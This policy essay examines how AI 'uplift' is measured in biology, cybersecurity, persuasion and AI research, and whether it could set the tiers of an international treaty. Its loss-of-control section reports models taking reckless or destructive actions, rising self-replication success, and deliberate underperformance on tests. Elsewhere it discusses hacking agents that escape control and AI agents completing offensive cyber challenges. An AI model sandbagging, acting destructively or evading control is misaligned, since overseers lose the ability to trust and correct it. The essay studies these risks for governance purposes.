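Most research on dangerous uplift concerns biology, but a ranking of AI capabilities would also have to cover hacking, persuasion and AI that speeds up AI research. Researchers in these fields measure uplift in different units. In biology they usually count the people who complete a laboratory task or write a workable plan. In cybersecurity they count completed attacks or measure the time attackers save. In persuasion they measure how far opinions move, and in software how much faster people work.

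### Cyberattacks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were novices or people with some technical background. Half could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants had eight hours to work through chains of challenges, with each chain forming a complete attack on a practice system.

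On the easiest of the three chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI, and the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These figures leave out everyone who failed, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the people being compared with and without AI are alike. If AI helped some slow people finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true time saving would be larger.

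AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and a reason to keep going. Safeguards may have reduced the uplift, since half of the AI users ran into refusals, and 40% of those who did had to follow up at least three times.

### Persuasion

AI persuasion usually changes the person it targets rather than the person it helps. The UK AI Security Institute separates human uplift studies, which test how useful a model is to its users, from "human-impact studies", which test how it affects them. It reports that models are becoming more persuasive and that people increasingly use AI to research political issues.

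Suppose researchers ask people to rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after they either talk to a chatbot or read a campaign leaflet. If the chatbot moves the average rating by 5 points and the leaflet moves it by 3, the uplift is 2 points. To work out the harm, a regulator would also need to know whether the change lasts, whether it affects how people vote, and whether the chatbot's arguments were true, because changing someone's mind with a sound argument does no harm. The average rating also leaves out scale, which may be the main advantage of a chatbot that can hold a million conversations at once.

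### Software and AI research

Faster programming is mostly a benefit, but AI developers' safety policies include thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because AI could advance faster than the work of making it safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how AI affects programming speed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Many people were surprised that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

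In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new developers. The confidence intervals for both estimates include the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. Uplift studies in general have this problem, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to join a control group.

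METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. But no group worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much faster either model made people than they would have been on their own.

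Gains in speed can also exceed gains in useful output. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the medians for the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People may use AI for things that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. Even the lower figures may be too high, since developers in the 2025 trial overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

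A large speedup on individual tasks can produce a much smaller gain in total output. METR (2026) works through an estimate in which Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, making people five times as fast. The calculation gives the affected tasks a weight of only 0.11, so it implies that total output rises by around 17%. METR suspects that this is still too high, because people may bring Claude the tasks it speeds up most.

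There is no control group for a whole company. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculates that if each line is worth as much as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

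METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. It estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

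Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one. The two figures have different baselines, but a range from 1.1 to 2.9 would leave open whether a company had doubled its pace. The cause of faster progress also matters. In April, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had improved on the previous trend, but attributed this to factors other than AI's help with research. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

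### Why the results have no natural order

| Field | What researchers measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Novices who completed the core laboratory tasks | 1.4 points lower |
| Cybersecurity | Novices who completed the easiest attack | 18 points higher |
| Cybersecurity | Speed of novices who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast |
| Software, early 2025 | Time that experienced developers needed | 19% longer |
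| AI research, 2026 | Speed with a newer model | 1.8 times as fast as with an older one |

Doubling someone's speed is not equivalent to doubling their chance of success, so the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues prefer does not put different kinds of uplift on one scale, even though it has no units. A criminal gang that works twice as fast can attack twice as many companies, but a person who wants to release one biological weapon, and has plenty of time, may gain almost nothing from finishing in half the time.

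To compare hazards, a regulator has to estimate how much harm the uplift would cause. Suppose AI raises the success rate of a common cyberattack by 18 points. If criminals attempt it 10,000 times a year and each success does $1 million in damage, AI adds 1,800 successes and $1.8 billion in damage a year. Suppose also that AI raises the success rate of a biological attack by 0.1 points, but a success would kill a million people. With one attempt a year, AI adds an expected 1,000 deaths a year.

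Someone then has to decide how 1,000 deaths compare with $1.8 billion. OpenAI has implicitly done so, since one of its definitions of severe harm sets the limit at 50 deaths or $1 billion, or $20 million per death. At that rate the biological capability is far worse, at $20 billion a year. But if there is only one attempt every 20 years, the figure falls to $1 billion a year and the cyberattack ranks higher. Nobody knows the true rate of attempts, and a more precise uplift study would not reveal it.

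Risk models can organize these estimates, but experts still have to supply many of the numbers. Persuasion is harder to include because people disagree about whether a changed vote is a harm and how much weight to give it.

### When an agent does the whole task

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If an agent does all the work, there may be no AI-assisted person to study. This has become a practical problem only recently. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguished helping with a cyberattack from executing one, and found that AI could not yet reliably carry out long attacks without people.

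RAND's researchers then gave the challenges from their trial to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with two models that were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers mainly helped by dealing with processes that had frozen.

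RAND had published the trial only four weeks earlier. A regulator who relied on it would have concluded that AI gave novices little help with the harder attacks, even though anyone who could install Claude Code could already complete them. But nobody was defending the practice systems, so agents might do worse against a company with a competent security team.

There are at least three ways to fit such an agent into a ranking. In an invented example, a person with no technical training tells an agent to break into a company's network and copy its customer records. The agent costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. The person could never do it alone, and a skilled criminal team with the same success rate would charge $20,000.

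A regulator could treat the operator as a novice with very large uplift. If the agent's success rate is a, whoever runs it, and the operator's success rate without AI is p₀, then

uplift = a − p₀.

For this operator the uplift is 90 − 0 = 90 percentage points. For an expert who would succeed 80% of the time anyway, it is 10 points. The gap reflects the fear that dangerous skills will spread to people who lack them. But when p₀ is zero, uplift equals the agent's own success rate, so ranking by uplift becomes ranking by raw capability. There is also little reason to run a trial with volunteers, who may lower the agent's success rate. Novices sometimes did so in biology, where models working alone often outscored the people using them.

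The regulator could instead compare the agent with hiring a human team. The agent is 1,000 times cheaper, so $20,000 buys about 900 successful break-ins instead of a 90% chance of one. This comparison still has a baseline, and it can distinguish between two agents that both succeed 90% of the time but at very different prices. It also resembles Anthropic's test of whether a model can replace a scarce specialist.

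According to The Decoder, METR has a related measure for legitimate work, which is the point at which an agent becomes more expensive than a human. The measure covers only AI working alone. METR thinks people who use AI wisely should do better than either humans or AI alone, but in some of its earlier work, people with AI did worse than people without it.

For crime, comparing the price of an AI agent with the price of a human team leaves out other obstacles. Someone who hires criminals has to find them, trust them and hope that none of them talks to the police. An agent removes most of those obstacles, though the company that runs it may notice and block the account. The comparison fails entirely if no human team could do the job at any price.

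Measuring agents by raw capability instead of uplift would be simpler. OpenAI already does this at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute ran a test of this kind in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It tried seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily each time the institute multiplied the computing power a model could use during the attack, with no sign of a plateau. A threshold based on such a test would therefore have to specify how much computing power the model can use.

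A raw-capability test of the break-in would record a 90% success rate against that kind of network. It would record the same rate even if criminals had already been doing the job for years with a free program, and in that case restricting the agent would prevent very little.

For cyberattacks, comparing the agent with a human team seems the most informative of these options, with raw capability as a fallback for attacks no team could carry out. But all three options consider only the attacker. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be helping defenders, and they recommend tests in which defenders can detect an attack and respond.

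### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Uplift is a poor measure of this hazard because nobody has to intend any harm. In its tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of goals that users had given it. If an accountant asked an agent to tidy up some files and it acted this way, the accountant would have gained no dangerous ability and might well be the victim.

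The formula for the harm that AI adds through misuse, N × (p₁ − p₀) × H, doesn't work for loss of control. N is the number of people who attempt an attack, p₁ and p₀ are their chances of success with and without AI, and H is the harm from a successful attack. In loss of control, no person attempts an attack, so N is zero and the formula gives zero however dangerous the system is. If the AI system itself counts as the attacker, p₀ is zero, because an AI system can't escape control in a world without AI. Marginal risk relative to a pre-AI baseline is then the same as absolute risk.

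For AI acting alone, evaluators have to ask other questions, such as whether a system could escape, whether it tends to behave in ways that make escape likely, and whether its surroundings would allow it. On the first question, the UK AI Security Institute reports that success rates on its simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model has to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It also found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform on tests when told to, though it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. If they began to, low scores on any test of dangerous capabilities would be hard to trust.

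The danger can also arise before release. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting its own staff use an early version widely, in case the model damaged the company's systems. The company assesses the risk from misaligned models, whose aims conflict with what people want, separately from the risk of weapons. In February 2026 METR began a pilot assessment of such misalignment risks from agents that AI companies use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

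Uplift is indirectly relevant to loss of control. If AI makes a developer's researchers much more productive, the company may sooner build systems it cannot control. That is one reason to keep measuring the speed of AI research. But those researchers mean no harm, and a doubling of their output doesn't show whether the resulting system will be safe.

### What this means for a single list

Advocates of uplift can reply that it was meant for assessing misuse and shouldn't be faulted for failing at something else. Some definitions support this reply, such as Gupta and colleagues', which covers only CBRN attacks. Paskov and colleagues define uplift more broadly, as AI's effect on how well people perform any task, but every human uplift study still requires a person who uses the AI.

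The reply is a good defence of uplift as a measure of misuse, but it includes the concession that uplift cannot rank every dangerous capability. It also makes cyberattacks by AI agents hard to classify, because they are plainly misuse but may involve little human work.

A single list of tiers could still work if each tier stood for a level of protection instead of an amount of uplift. Each hazard would then have its own test for entering a tier. The test for biology might be the share of novices who succeed, and the test for hacking agents might be their cost compared with a human team's. Loss of control might use a set of tests of what a system can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's High level already works roughly like this, with a different test for each hazard.

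To put biology and cyberattacks on one scale, someone would have to decide, for example, that a 10-point gain for novices in a laboratory calls for the same precautions as a hundredfold fall in the cost of a cyberattack. That is a judgement about harm, and it would be better to state it openly than to present the two figures as equal amounts of uplift.

Some systems would fall under more than one test. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* warns that advanced hacking agents could give criminal groups and poorer states abilities they now lack, and that such agents could escape control and obtain the money and computing power to keep themselves running. One of these agents might rank low for misuse if equally capable tools were already available, but high for loss of control. The higher tier should apply, because the agent could escape even if criminals already had similar tools.

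## Whether uplift can anchor the tiers of a treaty

A measure has to meet stricter requirements in a treaty than in a company's policy, because the parties distrust one another and each has something to gain from a favourable result. Its definition must be clear enough to show when a party has broken the rules. Laboratories in different countries must get the same result for the same model before the model is obsolete. The measure must also be hard to rig, and a government must be able to prove its result without revealing anything that would help someone build a weapon.

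### A clear definition

One international statement already relies on the idea of uplift without using the word. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The signatories spoke for themselves, not their governments, but they showed that people on both sides of a political rivalry can accept uplift as a reason to restrict AI.

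The red line would be a vague rule, though. It sets no threshold for "substantially". It also sets no baseline, which matters because a model may greatly increase a student's ability but not a weapons scientist's. A developer could also argue that a model that only helps with laboratory work doesn't help anyone "design" a weapon.

The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a group of governments that coordinate export controls, has faced the same problem. It asks its members to consider whether they can write "a clear and objective specification" of an item before they add it to their common lists of sensitive goods. Clarity is the easiest requirement for uplift to meet. Negotiators could write a clear specification if they named the task, the people, the baseline and the size of the effect. For example, a model might cross the line if it raises the share of second-year biology students who complete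 a certain task within eight weeks from 5% to at least 15%. Those numbers are arbitrary, as speed limits are, but they would still set a clear threshold.

### Whether two countries would get the same answer

Suppose a model does give that much help, and two countries each run a trial with an 80% chance of detecting it. Both will detect it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). But 32% of the time only one will find significant uplift, although both ran the same trial honestly on the same model. They could avoid many such disputes by agreeing beforehand to pool their data, which would raise the chance of detection to about 98%.

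Pooling helps less when a model's true uplift is close to the limit. If the uplift is exactly at the limit, each country's estimate will be above the limit about half the time, so the two countries will disagree about half the time, however many people they recruit. A treaty therefore needs a rule for borderline cases.

Two countries would also recruit different people. A model may help less in some languages, and a second-year biology student may have done far more laboratory work in one country than in another. Of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked at American institutions, so their experience probably comes mostly from the United States. Their proposed remedies, fixed model versions and standard control groups, would make trials in different countries easier to compare, but the participants would still differ.

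### Trials and release schedules

The Active Site trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. METR counts four leading models that companies launched while the trial was running. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so a trial on this scale cannot inform the decision to release the model.

About eight months passed between the first session and publication. If the best open-weight models stay about three months behind the best closed ones, people will be able to download a model as capable as the one tested roughly five months before the results of such a trial are published.

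In 2023 Anthropic hoped that governments and other companies would act together when models reached its capability thresholds. In February 2026 it admitted that this had mostly not happened, partly because the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, especially since stronger models were available by the time it ended. The company concluded that its own uncertainty makes a weak case for collective action. This counts heavily against using uplift alone to trigger treaty duties, because Anthropic wanted the thresholds to work and had better access to its models than any inspector is likely to get.

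METR's proposal of regular trials, with cheaper tests in between, would fit a treaty better than a trial for every model. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so researchers can add another model cheaply once they have recruited participants. They could also run a trial continuously and bring in new people as new models come out. At the Active Site price of $1.9 million, two trials a year for one hazard would cost $3.8 million, which governments could easily afford. Ten hazards would need 20 trials a year and at least 80 trained staff, if each trial still took four people a year of work. METR thinks that teams can work faster now that they have experience, but that some of the most important trials, such as those with teams of experts, will be much harder to run.

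### How to make uplift look small

A government that wants to protect its leading AI company can choose a trial design that makes the uplift look smaller, without falsifying data. In an invented example, AI raises the success rate by 20 percentage points in a fair trial.

| Design | Without AI | With AI | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair trial | 5% | 25% | 20 | 5 |
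| Nobody learns how to use the AI | 5% | 15% | 10 | 3 |
| Both groups get an excellent handbook | 20% | 30% | 10 | 1.5 |
| The task is easier | 80% | 90% | 10 | 1.1 |

All three changes halve the difference, and each has an innocent explanation. Many real attackers would have had no training in AI, a determined one might well find a good handbook, and an easier task may be safer to run. An inspector who suspected manipulation would struggle to prove it. The government could also keep the fair design but recruit too few people. With 20 people in each group, a trial would fail to detect the 20-point gain more often than not.

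McCaslin and colleagues note that some AI companies have compared their models with outdated scores from competitors, or tested several versions of a model to get the best result on a benchmark. Companies have also reported results only for models with safeguards on, so that the models looked less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. As a warning, the paper cites Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Carmakers and regulators at least agreed on what to measure, whereas the people running an uplift trial also choose the task and the participants.

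A country that is behind in AI might instead exaggerate the uplift from a rival's model to get that model restricted. It could do this by picking a task on which the model happens to be strong.

Uplift trials under a treaty could include a check like the one in many laboratory experiments, where researchers test a sample that they know should give a positive result. In each trial, a third group would use an older model whose uplift earlier trials had established. If the older model seemed to give no help, the trial would be too insensitive to clear the new one. The parties could also have one country's scientists choose the task and another's recruit the participants. The third group would raise the number of participants by half, and the same version of the older model would have to remain available.

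### Proof that gives nothing away

Much of the evidence that could settle a dispute is sensitive. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, for commercial or security reasons. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a government AI safety institute vouch for secret studies. That could reassure the public at home, but a rival government is unlikely to accept the word of an institute from the country whose model is in question.

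Using harmless tasks would solve part of the problem. Foreign inspectors could have watched the Active Site trial, for example, without seeing a weapon. But they would still have learned which steps novices find hard and which questions got useful answers from the models.

Listing a model in a treaty could itself be harmful. Listing a chemical reveals little that a toxicologist doesn't know, but if negotiators announce that a particular model triples a beginner's chance of making a weapon, they tell would-be attackers which model to use. This matters less for a closed model, since its developer can add safeguards before the announcement. If people have already downloaded the model, the parties may do better to keep the result secret, though the public could not then check that governments were applying the tiers fairly.

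### The reference actor among states

Countries differ in what their people can do without AI. Suppose a government-backed team in a country with few virologists has a 2% chance of completing a project, and a new model raises it to 22%. In a country with hundreds of virologists, the same model raises a similar team's chance from 60% to 65%. The uplift is 20 percentage points in the first country and 5 in the second, so the two governments could honestly put the same model in different tiers. The country with more virologists is also more likely to have built the model.

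Letting each government assign its own tier to a model would not work well, because people in different countries can use the same model over the internet. If the highest uplift in any country decided the tier, almost every capable model would end up in the top tier. The remaining option is to name one reference actor for all countries, such as a person with two years of university biology, $10,000 and no specialist to ask.

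Measuring uplift for a named actor works for terrorism, since a lone person with a little training has similar limits almost everywhere. It does not work for state weapons programmes, because negotiators would have to describe a typical programme and no government is likely to offer its own as the model.

Countries with few specialists may have a more basic objection. A model that can stand in for a missing virologist would help them most in fighting an epidemic, and a ranking by uplift would put it in the top tier for the same reason. Their governments could fairly suspect that richer countries, which already have the experts, were restricting technology that would let others catch up. A treaty could address this by guaranteeing every party supervised access to top-tier models for public health, but it would then need rules on who counts as a public health user.

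### What export controls teach

Export officials have argued for decades over foreign availability, a problem similar to a moving baseline. An item has foreign availability when buyers can get a comparable one from another country, so refusing to sell it achieves little.

Wassenaar members list a civilian item if it is a major or key element in making, using or improving military capabilities. They also consider whether it is available outside the group, whether they can control its export effectively and whether another agreement already covers it. The main list contains two stricter ones. The Sensitive List covers key elements of advanced conventional weapons whose spread would significantly undermine the group's aims, and the Very Sensitive List covers items essential to the most advanced of these weapons. Members thus rank goods partly by how much the goods add to what an army can do,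 which is similar to ranking AI by uplift. Members last updated the lists at their 2025 meeting, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*.

American law turns foreign availability into a procedure, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out. The bureau runs export controls within the Commerce Department. A company that wants a control removed has to produce evidence that a comparable item

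- is actually available to the country in question;
- comes from a source outside the United States;
- exists in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective;
- matches the American item in quality, including its performance and service life.

For countries such as China, "large enough" means enough to meet the country's military needs, so officials have a different reference actor for each destination. They can do this because a machine goes to one buyer in one place, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights. If they find that an item is available, the government lifts the control unless the President decides that national security requires keeping it. If the control stays, the President must negotiate with the supplying country to cut off the supply.

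Equipment for etching computer chips went through the whole process.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | An industry association claimed that Chinese companies made comparable equipment |
| September 2014 | The bureau began its assessment, during which it visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese machine |
| February 2015 | The Commerce Department agreed with the association and proposed that Wassenaar drop the item |
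| May 2015 | The United States eased its own licensing rules |
| December 2015 | Wassenaar members agreed to remove the item |
| September 2016 | The United States put the removal into effect |

The Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal, describes the visits and the decision. The bureau eased its own rules in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) and put the removal into effect in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The case took 26 months, even though nobody had to run an experiment and officials could inspect the machines in person.

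Such cases seem to be uncommon. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in *Export Controls* (1988) that officials had begun 35 assessments under the procedure and completed nine. Two led the government to drop a control, one on a type of saw and the other on a type of infrared detector. In four, officials found no foreign availability, and in three they decided that the existing rules did not require a licence anyway. The nine assessments took 16 months on average, against a standard of 90 days. A few more items came off the list later in 1987, but GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) had already found that the law was not reducing the number of controlled products as Congress intended. The only worked example in the bureau's current *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* is the etching case. According to PolicyRisk's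 *Commerce Seeks Info on Foreign Goods for Export Tweaks*, the bureau expected in 2026 to receive about two submissions a year, each taking 255 hours to prepare.

Some of the delay came from a dispute between the US Defense and Commerce Departments. Defense often disputed findings that would free an item from control and had never opposed a finding that kept one controlled. Commerce offered to let Defense officials read its evidence at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff and wanted copies. The two departments could not agree on how to share files about wafer saws, and the United States and China will find it much harder to share transcripts of people trying to make a virus.

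Governments also disregard availability when they think the stakes are high enough. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment to China before its Wassenaar partners agreed to do the same. Companies objected that foreign equipment outside American control could undercut the rules. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait. If a treaty's only test were uplift over existing models, its most powerful members might disregard that test for similar reasons.

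Officials can loosen controls on an item without removing it from the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security once dropped its licence requirement for exporting certain thermal cameras to 36 destinations, citing the cameras' growing availability worldwide, but made sellers report their transactions twice a year. An AI treaty could likewise move a model down to a reporting tier once many similar models were available.

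The most useful lesson from the Wassenaar lists is that members choose items for what they add to military power but define them by technical properties that an exporter can check. For example, the entry for computers sets a performance limit, which members raised from 8 to 12.5 "weighted teraflops" at the end of 2015. Customs officers can apply this limit without working out how much a computer would help a foreign army. Members also remove entries when the original reason proves false. In the same round, they dropped some fluorine-based plastics and seals after tests showed that these resisted heat and chemicals less well than believed.

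### What other proposals use

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed treaty proposals from 2023 to early 2025, most of which use compute thresholds. The review lists other measures that researchers have suggested adding, such as a model's size, training data and estimated capabilities, but it does not list uplift. One proposal relies on qualitative levels of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, and another covers models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. In many of the proposals, test results would decide whether a developer could continue, and those tests could still measure uplift.

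Tiers could also be based on expected harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a discussion of such tiers, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It proposes defining a tier by the chance of a given amount of harm wherever anyone can estimate it. For instance, society might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but not respective chances of 95% and 5%. Otherwise, it proposes using scenarios, and a model's capabilities alone only as a last resort.

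Expected harm is closer than uplift to what governments care about, because it includes how many people would attempt an attack and how well safeguards would stop them. But if tiers were based on expected harm, a model could change tier without being modified. For example, the expected harm from existing models would rise if intelligence agencies discovered a new terrorist group with scientific training. That makes sense within one country, but in a treaty, governments would have to show each other secret intelligence to justify a tier, or ask the others to trust them. Uplift leaves out the number of attackers, so scientists can measure it without secret intelligence.

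Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, so that a measurement error doesn't put a dangerous model in too low a tier. The buffer should be wider when the measurement is less certain and the tier is more dangerous. Buffers would give the parties a way to handle borderline models that two honest laboratories would place in different tiers.

### One possible design

A treaty could use uplift to decide which capabilities to list, and a proxy test to decide whether the rules for a listed capability apply to a particular model. Scientists from several countries would run trials to find out whether a kind of AI help makes a real difference. They would also run the proxy test, which is cheaper and needs no human users, on each model in the trials, and work out which score corresponds to the level of uplift that worries them. When a developer finished a new model, inspectors would need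 to run only the proxy test, which takes days.

The baseline would be tied to a specific date. Nobody can recreate the internet of an earlier year, but the parties could run one large trial, record how well the control group did without AI, and write that figure into the treaty.

Models that scored slightly below the trigger would go into a warning tier with lighter duties, one of which should be to prepare safeguards. METR points out that the filters that companies now use to block questions about weapons probably took months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to prove the danger will start too late.

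Reviews would take place at fixed intervals. Wassenaar members revise their lists once a year, and some researchers want to revise compute thresholds every couple of months. Six months seems reasonable for the proxy test, because people will train models on any similar test that becomes public. The parties would also have to decide what happens if a review is late. In the 1980s Congress considered automatically freeing an item from export controls if officials missed their deadline. For AI that would reward a government for stalling, so the existing tier should stay in force for a limited time.

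The following entry is an illustration. It comes from no actual treaty or proposal, and all the numbers are invented.

| Illustrative entry | Help for beginners in producing a known biological agent |
|---|---|
| Reason for listing | AI of this kind raises the reference actor's success rate on the reference task by at least 10 percentage points |
| Reference actor | An adult with at most two years of university biology, $10,000 and no access to a specialist |
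| Reference task | A harmless eight-week laboratory task, which the treaty body keeps secret |
| Baseline | 5%, the control group's success rate without AI in the treaty's 2027 trial |
| Trigger | A score of 60 or more out of 100 on a secret proxy test, with the model's safeguards off |
| Warning tier | A score from 50 to 59, or a trial that cannot rule out a 10-point rise |
| Duties in the warning tier | Report the model, prepare safeguards, keep the weights private and repeat the test within 90 days |
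| Duties after full listing | Screen users, protect the weights from theft and admit inspectors |
| Review | The proxy test every six months and the trial every year; if a review is late, the tier stays in force for up to 12 months |

### Where the entry could fail

The trigger and the trial may give opposite results. The 2025 model o3 beat 94% of virology experts in their own specialities, so it would very likely have crossed a trigger set at the level of a typical expert. But in the Active Site trial, where participants could use o3 among other models, people with AI did 1.4 percentage points worse on the core tasks. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, which rules out a 10-point rise. The treaty would therefore have classed o3 as dangerous at release and then as harmless once the trial results came out.

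The outcome also depends on whether the limit is a difference or a ratio. If the entry had set its limit at a doubling of the success rate instead of a 10-point rise, the models would have gone into the warning tier. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, too few to estimate the ratio precisely, so the trial could not have ruled out a doubling.

The treaty therefore has to specify whether the test or the trial prevails. A trial should probably overrule the test if the trial included the older model as a check and its users had practised with AI. Listing a closed model by mistake would restrict access to it for several months. Mistakenly clearing an open-weight model would do more damage, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

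Proxy tests also become less useful as models improve. If every leading model soon scores above 60, the listing will no longer separate dangerous models from the rest, and raising the trigger would take a new trial and the consent of all parties. The warning tier could also fill up, since Anthropic's experience suggests that uncertain results may be normal. Most developers would then be bound by that tier's duties, so negotiators should bargain over them at least as hard as over the top tier's.

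Fixing the baseline at 5% causes a different problem. By 2030, better instructional videos or simpler laboratory kits might let second-year students manage 12% without AI. A new model that raised them to 15% would reach the 10-point limit despite adding only 3 points. Each trial would still need its own control group to catch this.

Developers could also divide a capability between products. One model might be good at planning and another at troubleshooting, with each scoring 49 and the pair scoring 70. American export law addresses a similar trick: a company that has been refused a licence can get approval for a particular sale by proving foreign availability, but officials will not approve a series of small sales that together defeat the control. Inspectors would have to test models in combination, including models from different companies, and there are far too many combinations to test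 them all.

Finally, a country outside the treaty could release an equally capable model for anyone to download. The parties would then face the same question American officials faced over etching machines, but with much less time to answer it. They could lift the restriction, or keep it in place while negotiating with the supplier, as the President could. Under the rules GAO described in 1988, those negotiations could last up to 18 months, after which the control had to end. By then an open-weight model would have spread too widely for an agreement with its developer to matter, so the parties would have to negotiate with countries outside the treaty before the release.
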